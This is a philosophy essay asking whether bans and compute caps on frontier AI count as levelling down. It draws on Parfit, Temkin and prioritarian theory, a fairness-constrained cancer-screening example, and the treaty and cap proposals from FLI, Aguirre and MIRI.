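# Is Restricting Frontier AI a Form of Levelling Down?

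## What levelling down means, and how to test an AI restriction for it

Political philosophers use "levelling down" to mean reducing inequality by making some people worse off and no one better off. If a town closed its one good school, so that all its children went to equally bad ones, it would be levelling down if the children already at the bad schools gained nothing. The idea matters for AI because some proposals would keep frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, from people who would otherwise build or use it. The question is whether a rule that keeps the strongest AI from everyone makes some people worse off and benefits no one.

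Philosophers know levelling down mainly as an objection Derek Parfit raised against the view that inequality is bad in itself. No published work seems to apply it directly to limits on frontier AI, so applying it there means extending the philosophers' arguments to a case they did not write about.

### The restrictions at issue

A ban forbids anyone from building or running a given kind of AI system. A compute cap limits the computing power ("compute") that developers may use to train AI systems or to develop stronger ones. A delay postpones a system without forbidding it, as a six-month pause on training would. Restricted release gives only selected users access to a system or to its full abilities. An export control stops sellers in one country from supplying chips or AI technology to buyers in certain other countries.

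These instruments affect different people. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds significant downsides in moratoriums on data centres, six-month training pauses and taxes on tokens (the small pieces of text by which providers meter AI use). If a slowdown is necessary, it favours a hard limit on the compute that AI companies use for their own research and development. That limit would first affect the companies' laboratories, whereas a data-centre moratorium would affect anybody who buys AI services.

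### A strict definition

A rule levels down only if it makes some people worse off, makes nobody better off, and reduces inequality.

The second condition excludes most regulation that makes some people worse off. A speed limit makes drivers slightly worse off by making them late, but pedestrians gain from it. The condition also excludes redistribution, even when it is wasteful. If a tax takes 25 from one person and only 20 reaches another, 5 is lost, but the second person still gains. The third condition excludes losses that fall equally on everyone. A blackout that harms every household equally does not change the gap between rich and poor households.

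Levelling down can leave the worse-off with less too, provided they lose less than the better-off. In *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* (2008), the political philosopher Martin O'Neill considers a population in which half the people are at 100 and half at 150, and then everyone drops to 99. This is still levelling down, because the worse-off lose 1 and the better-off lose 51.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) identifies related cases in which constraints meant to make an automated system fairer left some groups significantly worse off. Such a constraint meets the first condition, and whether it meets the other two depends on what happens to everyone else.

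"Better off" is harder to define. When a class-ridden society becomes more equal and somewhat poorer, people who no longer have to defer to their superiors gain self-respect, even if the loss of income outweighs that gain. O'Neill thinks nearly every real case is like this, since a smaller gap almost always benefits somebody in some respect. He is probably right, so if "no one better off" meant "no one better off in any respect", almost nothing would count as levelling down and the term would be useless. The workable reading is that no one is better off on balance, with any partial gains noted beside the verdict. Someone who loses a strong AI system, but is no longer at the mercy of people who had a stronger one, has both a loss and a gain to weigh.

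The figures in this weighing have to measure well-being, not resources such as equipment. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) treats each unit as a roughly equal benefit, whoever receives it. The units therefore cannot be equal quantities of resources, because the same resources usually do more for people who have less. He also warns that such figures look more precise than the facts they represent.

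The difference between benefit and resource is large for AI because AI can be partly a positional good, meaning that its value to its holder depends on how much of it others have. Suppose a cap deprives one party to a contract of a superior negotiating agent. The other party gets a better contract with the same software as before, so counting only software would miss its gain.

### Three views and one example

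Suppose a society has two groups of equal size, and everyone within a group is equally well off. In outcome A, only the first group benefits from the strongest AI, so its welfare is 100 while the second group's is 40. In outcome B, a rule keeps that AI from everyone and has no other effect, so both groups are at 40. In outcome C, the first group gives up part of its advantage to help the second, which puts the first at 75 and the second at 60.

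| Outcome | First group | Second group | Gap | Sum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 60 | 140 | 16.3 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 | 12.6 |
| C | 75 | 60 | 15 | 135 | 16.4 |

The last two columns count one person from each group. Going from A to B is levelling down in the strict sense, because the first group loses 60, the second gains nothing, and the gap closes. Going from A to C is slightly wasteful redistribution, since 25 is lost for every 20 gained.

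Egalitarians think it matters how people fare compared with one another. In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) divides them into two camps. Telic egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself, whatever its cause. Deontic egalitarians think it is unjust when it arises in the wrong way, so they cannot judge from the table alone whether A is objectionable. They also need to know how the first group got ahead.

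Someone who cared about the gap and nothing else would rank B first, C second and A last. Hardly anybody holds that view. Most egalitarians are what Parfit calls pluralists, who also think it better when people are better off, and who therefore have to trade the two values against each other. One simple way to write down such a trade is to take the sum and subtract the gap multiplied by some weight, k:

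- A scores 140 − 60k
- B scores 80
- C scores 135 − 15k

With k at one half, A, B and C score 110, 80 and 127.5, so C ranks highest. B overtakes A only once k passes 1, and C only once k passes about 3.7. In this simple case, a moderate egalitarian sets k below 1, so that closing a gap never makes up for a loss that benefits nobody, while a strong egalitarian sets it above 1, so that it sometimes does. Even a small weight above zero gives B some credit for having no gap. That credit is the target of the levelling-down objection, which is that anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must call the change from A to B better in at least one respect.

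Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and they give no weight in itself to how the recipient compares with others. Parfit's analogy is that people at high altitude find it harder to breathe, and would find it just as hard if no one were lower down. In the same way, a person at 40 has a strong claim to help because 40 is low, whether or not anyone else is at 100.

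The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the standard formula. Take each person's well-being, put it through a function g that always rises but rises ever more slowly, and add up the results:

score = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

The square root is such a function, and the last column of the table uses it. B comes last by a wide margin, and it would come last on any function of this kind, because going from A to B lowers one term and raises none. A and C are much closer, and their order depends on the function. If g raises well-being to the power 0.7 instead of 0.5, which gives less priority to the worse off, A beats C by 38.3 to 38.1. So two prioritarians can disagree about how much the first group should share while both ranking B last.

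An egalitarian could reach the same ranking. According to the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, for every prioritarian formula there is some measure of inequality that, when subtracted from the sum of well-being, ranks all outcomes the same way. An egalitarian and a prioritarian may therefore agree on every choice and still disagree about whether anything good happened in B, so only their reasons can distinguish them.

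Sufficientarians hold that what matters is that everyone has enough, meaning at least some threshold amount. Knight (2021), in *Enough Is Too Much*, distinguishes two forms of this view. In the early, pure form, providing enough is the only distributive goal. In the milder form that most sufficientarians now hold, providing enough comes first and other goals may follow. Harry Frankfurt developed the pure form, and he argues in *On Inequality* that if everyone had enough money, it would be of no particular concern whether some had more.

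If the threshold is 40, everyone has enough in A, B and C. On the pure view the three outcomes are then equally good, so a pure sufficientarian objects neither to A's large gap nor to B, although B takes 60 points from each person in half the population. The milder view, in the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, compares outcomes that do equally well up to the threshold by the well-being above it, which again puts B last. The ranking also depends heavily on the threshold. At 60, C is the only outcome in which everyone has enough.

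John Rawls's principle gives a less settled answer. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he proposed that social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. C clearly does best by that standard, but the choice between A and B depends on the wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) describes two readings. If the principle forbids inequalities that fail to benefit the worst-off, A is forbidden, since its gap does nothing for the people at 40, and B is allowed. If it forbids only inequalities that harm the worst-off, A is allowed. According to the same entry, Rawls rejected levelling down, so the looser reading is the natural one here.

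### Five questions to put to a rule

Real restrictions do not arrive with numbers attached, and people argue about every entry in the table. Five questions bring most of the argument into the open:

1. Who loses by the rule?
2. Who gains by it?
3. Against what baseline?
4. Does the gap between better-off and worse-off people shrink?
5. Is the shrinking gap the reason for the rule?

The answers to the first four questions show whether the rule levels down, and the answer to the fifth shows whether the levelling-down objection applies to the rule's defenders.

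The people who lose from a limit on frontier AI include some who never had the system. A patient whose treatment would have come sooner with a stronger model has lost something, even if nobody can ever identify that patient. The gains are just as easy to overlook, because the main one supporters claim is that a disaster does not happen. Some people would have escaped that disaster anyway. Whether the lower risk benefits them depends on whether we judge people's shares in prospect, by their expected value before the risk resolves, or in outcome, by what they end up with.

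The verdict depends more on the baseline, the situation we compare the rule with, than on any other item on the list. Suppose everyone stands at 40 points today and a cap will keep everyone there. Compared with today, nobody loses anything. Compared with a future in which the strongest AI lifts half the population to 100 and leaves the other half at 40, the cap is a pure case of levelling down. But if the first group would reach 100 without the cap and use its position to push the second group down to 20, the cap saves the second group 20 points and is not levelling down.

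The relevant comparison is with what would happen without the rule, and today's situation is a poor guide to that because AI is changing so fast. Much of the disagreement over AI limits is about what would happen without them.

Showing that a rule is not levelling down does not justify it. In the last case, the cap lowers each member of the first group by 60 to prevent a loss of 20 for each member of the second. On the square-root formula, the outcome is still worse with the cap (12.6) than without it (14.5). The cap would score higher only if the second group would otherwise fall below about 7.

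A different rule may also be possible. If there were a workable way to reach C, both groups would be worse off under the cap than they had to be, whatever would have happened with no rule.

Some restrictions widen the gap. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website fast.ai, argued that the ideas behind proposed frontier AI rules would leave the strongest systems closed to everyone outside a few companies. The public would get only limited access, such as a chat interface, while the companies kept the models themselves. If that forecast is right, people inside the companies stay at 100 or climb higher and everyone else falls behind. That would be a serious objection, arguably a worse one than levelling down, but it is the opposite objection because levelling down narrows the gap.

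The gap can also change slowly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, describes two effects of cheaper chips and better training methods. More developers can afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect), and each developer can reach a higher ability than before (the performance effect). Under a cap on training compute, developers far below the cap could keep spending more and catching up, while those already at it could improve only through better methods. So a cap that in its first year hardly alters the gap in what developers can build might close much of it later. Levelling down, however, concerns the gap in how well people's lives go, which is a separate question.

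Relational egalitarians, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, care less about how much each person has than about whether people relate as equals, without domination or rank. For them, a rule that kept a few firms from acquiring unchecked power over everyone else would close the gap that matters, even if it left everybody's income unchanged.

The remaining question is why people support the restriction. The case for what another Effective Altruism Forum essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls "capability restraint" rests on the safety of people and of civilisation. A person can accept that case and think equality worthless. If the danger turned out never to have existed, the rule might have levelled down, since the definition concerns effects and not motives. But its supporters would have made a mistake about risk, and the levelling-down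 objection, which is about what people value, would not apply to them.

People's stated reasons for supporting a restriction are not always their real ones, and there is a rough way to check. Suppose someone proved that a particular AI system was safe, but only rich customers could afford it for now. A person who supported restricting it for safety would now allow its release. A person who still wanted to withhold it, believing that nobody should have it until everybody can, has equality as a reason and has to explain how withholding it helps the people who couldn't have afforded it anyway.

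## Equality gained only by loss: Parfit's blind and sighted people, and a cancer-screening model

Someone who would withhold a safe AI system until everybody can afford it may think the gap between people who have it and people who don't is bad in itself, without believing that withholding it helps anyone. Parfit examined this view in the 1991 lecture that gave the levelling-down objection its name. His examples concern eyesight, but Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, found that common methods for making prediction software fairer can have a similar levelling-down effect, usually unintentionally.

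### Objecting to a gap, and objecting to how it arose

Inequality can cause envy and conflict, or put some people in the power of others, but someone who objects to inequality only because of these effects is not a telic egalitarian.

To separate inequality from its effects, Parfit imagines a world whose two halves do not know of each other, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. In one version, half the people have a well-being level of 100 and half have 200. In the other, everybody has 140. Average well-being is higher in the first version (150 against 140), and its inequality cannot cause envy or domination. Anyone who still prefers the second version because it is more equal must think inequality is bad even when it affects nobody.

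Deontic egalitarians cannot say that, because their complaint is about conduct and nobody in the divided world has done anything wrong. Suppose we are about to share out some goods equally when a gust of wind scatters them unequally. On the telic view, we have a reason to gather them up and start again. On many deontic views we have none, because the rule is only that whoever distributes goods should do so equally, and here nobody distributed anything.

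So the telic view applies to many more cases. In its simplest version, it is bad that Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than people today, although nobody can be blamed for it. A person can hold both views, and O'Neill thinks the most plausible forms of egalitarianism do not fit neatly into either. The distinction is still useful, because only the telic part of someone's view is open to the levelling-down objection.

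### Moving an eye and destroying one

If every inequality is bad, it is bad that some people can see while others are blind. We would then have a reason to take one eye from some of the sighted and give it to the blind, which many people find horrific.

Parfit imagines that, after some genetic change, every birth produces twins, one of whom is always blind, and that surgeons always transplant one eye from the sighted twin to the blind twin. He finds this policy less horrific than it sounds and is inclined to approve of it. Someone who thinks that people have a right to keep their own organs may disagree, but can still accept that a world where everyone has one eye is in one way better than a world where half have two and half have none, since it is much better for everyone who would otherwise be blind.

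The transplant is therefore not levelling down, since one twin loses an eye and the other gains sight. Now suppose that the surgeons remove the eyes of the sighted and throw them away. Or leave the surgeons out, and suppose that an illness blinds only people who could see. Nobody gains, but the gap closes all the same. The argument then runs like this:

1. If inequality is bad in itself, its disappearance is in one way a change for the better, however it comes about.
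2. A misfortune that strikes only the better off, and brings them down to everyone else's level, makes inequality disappear.
3. So telic egalitarians must find such a misfortune in one way welcome, although it is worse for some people and better for nobody.
4. But nothing about it is welcome.
5. So inequality is not bad in itself.

The illness is a cleaner test than the surgery because it involves no wrongdoing. Our horror at the surgery might come from what the surgeons do to their patients.

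Egalitarians would gain little by replying that only inequality in resources is bad, so that eyesight does not count. They would still have to say that a natural disaster was in one way good if it destroyed all the extra resources of the better off and benefited nobody. They would also have to explain why natural inequality is bad when it concerns land or money but not when it concerns sight.

A deontic egalitarian can avoid the argument by not accepting that inequality is bad in itself. On that view, we may have a reason to remove inequality only when, and only because, doing so benefits the people who are worse off. But a deontic egalitarian then cannot say that a world with everyone at 140 is better than the divided world, and may find it harder to explain why we should redistribute advantages that nobody gained unfairly.

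### "Better in one respect" and "we ought to do it"

Critics of egalitarianism sometimes conflate the charge that egalitarians must sometimes want us to blind sighted people with the charge that they must see something good in the result if somebody does.

Pluralists can easily answer the first charge. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the philosopher Larry Temkin says that a world where only some people are blind is in some respect worse than a world where everyone is. But he denies that it would be better to blind everyone: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some."

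A few egalitarians go further. Parfit quotes Christopher Ake, who thought that imposing a burden purely to restore equality on a person who had come into good fortune would, strictly speaking, be just, although other values override justice. The first charge does apply to strong egalitarians, who think closing a gap can make up for a loss that benefits nobody.

Moderates never accept that trade. Critics have said that equality then has no work to do, but the figures show otherwise. Take the earlier formula, the sum minus k times the gap, and three of Parfit's outcomes:

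| Outcome | Score | Score with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Half at 100, half at 200 | 300 − 100k | 240 |
| Half at 70, half at 200 | 270 − 130k | 192 |

With k at 0.6, a moderate welcomes a gap of 100 if the worse off lose nothing, but refuses a gain of 100 for one person if another loses 30. A utilitarian would accept both. The same holds for any k between about 0.54 and 1, so moderates can disagree with utilitarians about what to do without ever favouring levelling down.

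Shelly Kagan suggested a harder case, in which a very few people become much better off than everyone else. The sum of well-being hardly rises, but inequality rises a great deal if we measure it by how far people are from the best-off person. Parfit replies that inequality does not rise much on measures he finds more plausible, such as how far people are from the average. Anyone who worries about a few people having sole use of the strongest AI is describing a case like Kagan's, and has to say which measure of inequality they mean.

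None of this answers the second charge, because a moderate who thinks the blinding illness is terrible on balance must still count something in its favour.

### Does a better outcome have to be better for somebody?

Many people who deny that universal blindness would be better in even one respect seem to rely on the principle that no outcome can be better or worse than another unless it is better or worse for somebody. Temkin calls this principle the Slogan. He points out that the levelling-down objection needs its strongest form, on which an outcome can't be better even in one respect unless it is better for somebody. A weaker form would let egalitarians say that universal blindness is worse overall but better in terms of equality.

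He offers two kinds of counterexample. The first, taken from Parfit, is about future people. A generation can have children now and use up natural resources, or wait a few years, conserve the resources, and have children who fare much better. Using up the resources is worse for nobody, because the parents do better and their children would not have existed if they had waited. Most people still think it is the worse policy. A defender of the Slogan could restrict it to cases in which the same people exist whatever we do.

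The second is about desert and compares two afterlives. In one, saints do well and sinners do badly, as they deserve. In the other, nobody does worse than in the first, but the sinners do better than the saints. Most people think something is wrong with the second afterlife, although it harms no one.

The philosopher and economist John Broome replied that this does harm someone, because the saints suffer an injustice and injustice is bad for its victims. Temkin then imagines a world containing only sinners, all of whom enjoy lives fit for saints. The injustice could be bad only for the sinners, and they benefit greatly from it. Broome accepts this and concludes that such a world contains no injustice, because retributive justice is about how people fare relative to one another. Temkin thinks it can't be only about that. Otherwise, a world where decent citizens and violent thugs all lead wonderful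 lives would be no more just than one where they all lead miserable lives, provided the citizens stayed proportionately ahead.

Ramsay (2005) defends the Slogan in a different way. Critics often say that it wrongly excludes the values of freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights, but Ramsay argues that we can understand each of them as good for people. Equality of outcome is the exception. If that is right, accepting the Slogan means giving up little except telic egalitarianism.

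Temkin's cases make the Slogan look unsafe as a universal rule, but they don't show that equality is one of the exceptions. A person can think it bad that murderers flourish and still see nothing good in everyone going blind. Temkin says he doesn't understand that position, since without the Slogan the objection is just an insistent denial of what egalitarians believe. This seems too quick, because the judgment that nothing good happens when an illness blinds the sighted is at least as firm as any principle that might explain it. Parfit also thought that the Slogan added nothing to the objection, and that the objection had great force without being decisive, which seems about right.

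### A repair, and a countercharge

Conditional egalitarians hold that equality is valuable in itself, but only if it benefits at least one person. This seems to answer the levelling-down objection, because levelling down benefits nobody. Holtug (2007) argues in *A Note on Conditional Egalitarianism* that it is not a plausible answer.

One difficulty appears if the levelling happens in two steps. Weber (2014), in *Prioritarianism*, describes such a sequence, and numbers make it easier to follow:

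- At the start, the first group is at 100 and the second at 40.
- In the first step, the first group falls to 39 and the second rises to 41.
- In the second step, both groups move to 40.

Each step narrows the gap and benefits somebody, so a conditional egalitarian should count each as an improvement in equality. Together, the two steps take the first group from 100 to 40 and leave the second where it began, which is levelling down. The conditional egalitarian must either count the whole sequence as an improvement in equality too or say that two such improvements can add up to none.

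Other philosophers have raised the objection against prioritarians, who are supposed to be immune to it. Brown (2003), in *Giving Up Levelling Down*, thinks the problem comes from the phrase "better in this or that respect", which nobody had analysed. As Weber explains it, Brown's proposal is roughly that one outcome is better than another in some respect if it would be better overall were that respect the only relevant difference between them.

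Two people at 100 and 40 have the same total, 140, as two people at 70, so the relevant difference seems to be equality. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots gives the first pair 16.3 and the second 16.7, and so prefers the equal pair. By Brown's test, prioritarians too must think that equality makes outcomes better in one respect, including the outcome in which everyone is blind.

Ingmar Persson has argued that levelling down could be a bigger problem for prioritarians than for egalitarians. When the better off are levelled down, they lose the benefits prioritarians value least, so the average moral value of the remaining benefits rises. Under the square-root formula, two people at 100 and 40 have a total moral value of 16.3 across 140 units of well-being, or about 0.12 per unit. With both at 40, the total falls to 12.6, but the average rises to about 0.16.

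Weber replies to Persson that prioritarians care about the total, not the average. Levelling down might also raise the proportion of people who like scrambled eggs, but that is no problem for anyone who attaches no value to that proportion. Porter (2011), in *Prioritarianism and the Levelling Down Objection*, notes that Persson needs the premise that indifference to the average implies indifference to the total. That premise is hard to believe, because a worker can care about her total pay without caring about her average hourly rate.

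Weber gives Brown a similar answer. Even if prioritarians must call the levelled-down outcome better in terms of equality, they do not value equality for its own sake. The objection has force against telic egalitarians because the loss counts as an improvement by their own standard.

He does identify one mistake prioritarians can make, which is to weight the whole of a person's gain or loss by the level at which that person starts. If someone at 100 and someone at 40 then change places, the gain outweighs the loss, so the swap counts as an improvement, and so does swapping them back. With these weights, a series of apparent improvements can end in a levelled-down outcome. Weighting each unit of well-being by the level at which it falls, as the square-root formula does, avoids the problem.

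Temkin also draws a variant of the countercharge from Persson. Prioritarians think that giving 20 points to a person at 40 improves the world more than giving 20 points to a person at 100, although both benefit equally. So they already believe that the value of an outcome depends on more than how much it benefits people. They do, but they can still hold that nothing is better unless somebody benefits.

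### The cups without handles

In *Reflections on Equality, Value and Paradox*, the philosopher Saul Smilansky (2015) tells a family story that shows what people dislike about levelling down better than most of the formal cases do. His mother was on guard duty at a kibbutz one night when she heard banging from the kitchen and found a man knocking the handles off the collective's cups. He explained that a few cups had already lost their handles, so no one should have a cup with one.

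Smilansky thinks the cups case offends us because it shows disregard for everything of value except equality, not simply because people lose and nobody gains. We sometimes insist on sacrifices that help nobody. In a power shortage, we expect everyone to leave their air conditioning off, including three people whose use is too small to matter, even on a day when enough others are complying.

The air-conditioning rule benefits people because the grid would fail without it, even though the last few people's compliance achieves nothing. A limit on AI can likewise look wasteful if we consider only a single developer whose system would have been harmless, so the test for levelling down has to apply to the rule as a whole. The man with the hammer can't use that defence, since his rule as a whole benefited no one.

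### Equal recall in cancer screening

Programmers who want prediction software to treat groups fairly usually pick a statistic and make it equal across groups. A common choice is recall, which in cancer screening is the share of future cancer patients whom the system flags as high risk.

Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a system for predicting lung cancer that has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. Its designers can respond by relabelling as "high risk" the Black patients whose predictions were least certain. More Black patients then get unnecessary scans, but the system misses fewer of their cancers, and missing a cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan. Beyond a certain point, further relabelling reduces accuracy too much. If a gap in recall remains, the designers can also close it by relabelling some white patients as "low risk".

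A program that has to equalise recall while losing as little accuracy as possible will normally do some of both, though that sounds perverse. To see why, suppose the system gives each patient a correct probability of developing cancer. It labels the most patients correctly by flagging everyone above 50%.

Relabelling a patient with a 45% chance of cancer as high risk lowers the chance that the label is correct from 55% to 45%. On average, the system loses 0.1 correct predictions and catches 0.45 more cancers, a loss of about 0.2 correct predictions per extra cancer caught. This loss grows as the patient's risk falls, reaching 0.5 at 40% and 3 at 20%.

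On the other side, relabelling a white patient at 55% as low risk also costs only a tenth of a correct prediction. The first cancers given up in the better-served group are very cheap in accuracy, however expensive they are for the patients. The program therefore raises one group's recall and lowers the other's until the next step costs the same on both sides. If the groups contain equal numbers of future cancers, that happens when

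1/t₁ + 1/t₂ = 4

where t₁ and t₂ are the probabilities above which the system flags patients in each group. When the bar for Black patients drops to 40%, the bar for white patients rises to about 67%. The system then labels as low risk a white patient to whom it gives a 60% chance of cancer.

A real screening programme would set both bars lower, because a missed cancer is worse than a needless scan, but the trade between them would remain. If the better-served group is much larger, lowering its recall by one point misses more cancers and reduces accuracy more, so more of the adjustment falls on the smaller group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in 2017 that adjusting both groups in this way is optimal when the probabilities are accurate.

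The equality rule doesn't prevent this, because any equal recall for both groups satisfies it, whether 90%, 10% or zero.

Whether the result is levelling down depends on the baseline. Compared with the original system, Black patients gain. The better comparison is a system that lowers the threshold for Black patients to 40% and leaves the threshold for white patients unchanged. Against that baseline, the equalised system finds no more cancers among Black patients and fewer among white patients. Some white patients avoid an unnecessary scan, but on balance white patients lose and nobody else gains.

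If a hospital could scan only a fixed number of people, removing some white patients from the list would free places for Black patients, and the policy would be redistribution rather than levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that these programs have no information about how much of any resource is available.

### What happened in the software

The lung-cancer system is imaginary, but they also ran two widely used fairness toolkits on real data. The first was Fairlearn, which they ran with the code from its quick-start guide and the Adult dataset, a standard set of US census records. They changed the code to run once for each of three equality measures, and allowed deeper decision trees so that the models could tell the groups apart. In every run the worse-off group improved and the better-off group got worse. Men got worse results when the measure was recall or the rate of favourable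 decisions, and women did when it was the true negative rate, the share of negative cases that the model labels correctly.

The other toolkit was IBM's AI Fairness 360. Some of its code samples failed to make anything fairer even on their own training data. One that did work raised the figures for women and lowered them for men. (The text gives the data for this run as German credit records, although the caption to the results names the Adult dataset.)

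These runs alone do not prove levelling down, as Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge, because one group rose while the other fell, and the fall might have been necessary for the rise. Standard reports make levelling down hard to detect because they give the difference between the groups but not the level of each, so a reader can see that the gap shrank but not which group's level changed.

The clearest case comes from image recognition, where Zietlow and colleagues (2022) found that most of the methods they examined for equalising error rates between groups improved equality of recall by lowering average recall for every group. This is levelling down in the strict sense, because the worse off lose too, as when everyone drops to 99 in O'Neill's example. None of the methods had measured error rates on held-out data, meaning examples kept back from training. Large image models can fit their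 training examples perfectly, so errors on those examples are almost useless for predicting errors on new ones. The methods had probably just made the models worse for every group, which leaves less room for a gap between groups.

### Could the loss be worth it?

Deliberate levelling down also happens outside software, and it sometimes serves a purpose. In one of the legal examples that Mittelstadt and colleagues collect, a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, and the city closed them all. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. The closure treated everyone alike but gave Black residents nothing, and the city's motive was to avoid sharing the pools rather than to achieve equality.

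Benton County in Oregon also withdrew something from everyone. Facing a lawsuit meant to prevent same-sex couples from marrying, it stopped issuing marriage licences to any couple until the courts had settled the state's marriage law. Supporters of same-sex marriage saw this temporary suspension as a step towards extending marriage to everyone.

Software developers could do something similar by lowering a model's performance for the better-served group, so that nobody would buy it until it worked for all groups. Someone who valued equality only for its effects could accept this reason for levelling down. This justification requires somebody to choose the loss, state its purpose, and end it once that purpose is achieved. In fairness software, the loss is usually an unnoticed by-product, which Mittelstadt and colleagues call "strict egalitarianism by default".

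### Minimum rates

They propose requiring sufficient rates instead of equal ones. A minimum rate constraint requires every group's recall, precision, or rate of favourable decisions to be at least a stated figure. Lowering the better-served group's rate does not help satisfy this constraint, so there is no reason to lower it unless doing so is needed to raise another group's rate.

They tested this on the Adult data by giving each group its own adjustable threshold and keeping only models that no other model beat on both accuracy and fairness. Under an equality rule, men's rate of favourable decisions fell steadily as the gap between men and women closed. When they instead set a minimum rate and raised it, women's rate climbed until it reached men's, and then the two rose together. In a direct comparison, women could reach the same rate as under the equality rule without any drop in the men's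 rate or accuracy, so the men's loss was unnecessary.

For a given degree of equality, minimum rates typically produce a less accurate model than an equality rule does, because the program can no longer reach equality by lowering a group's rate below the minimum. The results also come from training data, which the researchers chose because unseen data would have made the plots noisier. And a higher rate isn't always a benefit. Mammography screening has led to unnecessary operations, so a rule that kept increasing the number of women it flagged could harm the people it was meant to help.

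A minimum rate is a sufficientarian rule, so objections to sufficientarianism apply to it. Someone has to choose the minimum, and once every group reaches it, the rule gives no reason to close any remaining gap. With a minimum of 80%, recall of 81% for one group and 99% for another would pass. A telic egalitarian would see something bad in that gap. A prioritarian would not object to the gap itself, but would still want to raise the 81% if that could be done with a reasonable burden on others.

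These experiments are dated. The Fairlearn runs used decision trees and a table of census records, which are very different from the general-purpose systems of 2026. But the threshold arithmetic holds for any system that produces accurate probabilities, and the problem continued after 2023, since Baumann was still describing related cases in 2025.

In both the blinding illness and the equalised screening system, some people are made worse off and the only possible benefit is a smaller gap. Nobody receives the eyes of the people who go blind, and missing cancers among white patients does not help doctors find any more among Black patients. The cases differ in who accepts the trade. Temkin sees some value in the smaller gap but would never blind anyone to achieve it. A programmer who sets recall to be equal may have no view about the value of equality, yet some patients' cancers go undetected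 as a result.

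## A worldwide ban or cap on the most powerful AI

People who want a worldwide ban on the most powerful AI believe that such systems could cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction. If a ban prevents one, it benefits everyone the catastrophe would have harmed, including people who would never have used the systems. If there was no catastrophe to prevent, the ban takes something valuable from some people and may give nothing to anyone. Nobody knows in advance which it will be, so judging the ban requires a way to evaluate policies under risk, which the cases of the blinding illness and the cancer-screening system did not.

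### Three proposals

The loosest proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". They would lift the ban only if scientists broadly agreed that developing it would be safe and controllable, and there was "strong public buy-in".

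The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 71,000 people have signed. In the organisers' own polling, reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. The statement contains no compute limit or enforcement plan. People could still use any AI short of superintelligence.

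Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist and the institute's executive director, proposes two caps on AI compute in the chapter *How to not build AGI* of *Keep the Future Human*. Both are expressed in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations that chips perform). The first limits the total compute behind any output of an AI system to 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any system had used when he wrote. This total includes training, data preparation and running the system, and, according to an appendix, the compute of any other AI that produced the data. The second limits the speed at which a system runs to 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

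Aguirre intends these caps to stop superintelligence. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as AI that is at once highly capable, highly autonomous and very general, he relies mainly on licensing and on strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm without proof of fault. People would keep what he calls "Tool AI", and he thinks we might lose "surprisingly little". Another chapter, *Engineering the future*, includes among these tools narrow systems that outperform people at one task, general systems no better than people, and very capable systems that answer questions but do not act by themselves.

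The strictest and most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It has four rules on training:

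- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Training above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Training below 10²² FLOP needs no permission.

The highest of these limits is a thousandth of Aguirre's, and some models had already passed it by 2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about three times as much computation. Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would also have to keep them in declared facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters estimate that sixteen chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

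Countries would also have to stop research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, because on past trends the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years to hold ability constant.

Scher and colleagues would allow more AI than these numbers suggest. People could keep running existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis, would remain legal. The coalition's technical body could also exempt safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities its director considered safe, and could let exempt projects train above the main limit under supervision.

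Under the rule on existing models, a company that trained a strong model before the treaty could keep selling it, while a newcomer could not legally train one as strong. The treaty might therefore narrow the gap between people who use the strongest AI and people who do not, while protecting the lead of the companies that sell it.

### If nothing would have gone wrong

Suppose again that a society has two equal groups. Without a cap, the strongest AI puts the first group at 100, while the second group stays at 40. With a cap, the first group is at 60 and the second is still at 40. The first group loses 40 points, rather than the 60 it lost in the earlier example, because all three proposals leave people with useful AI.

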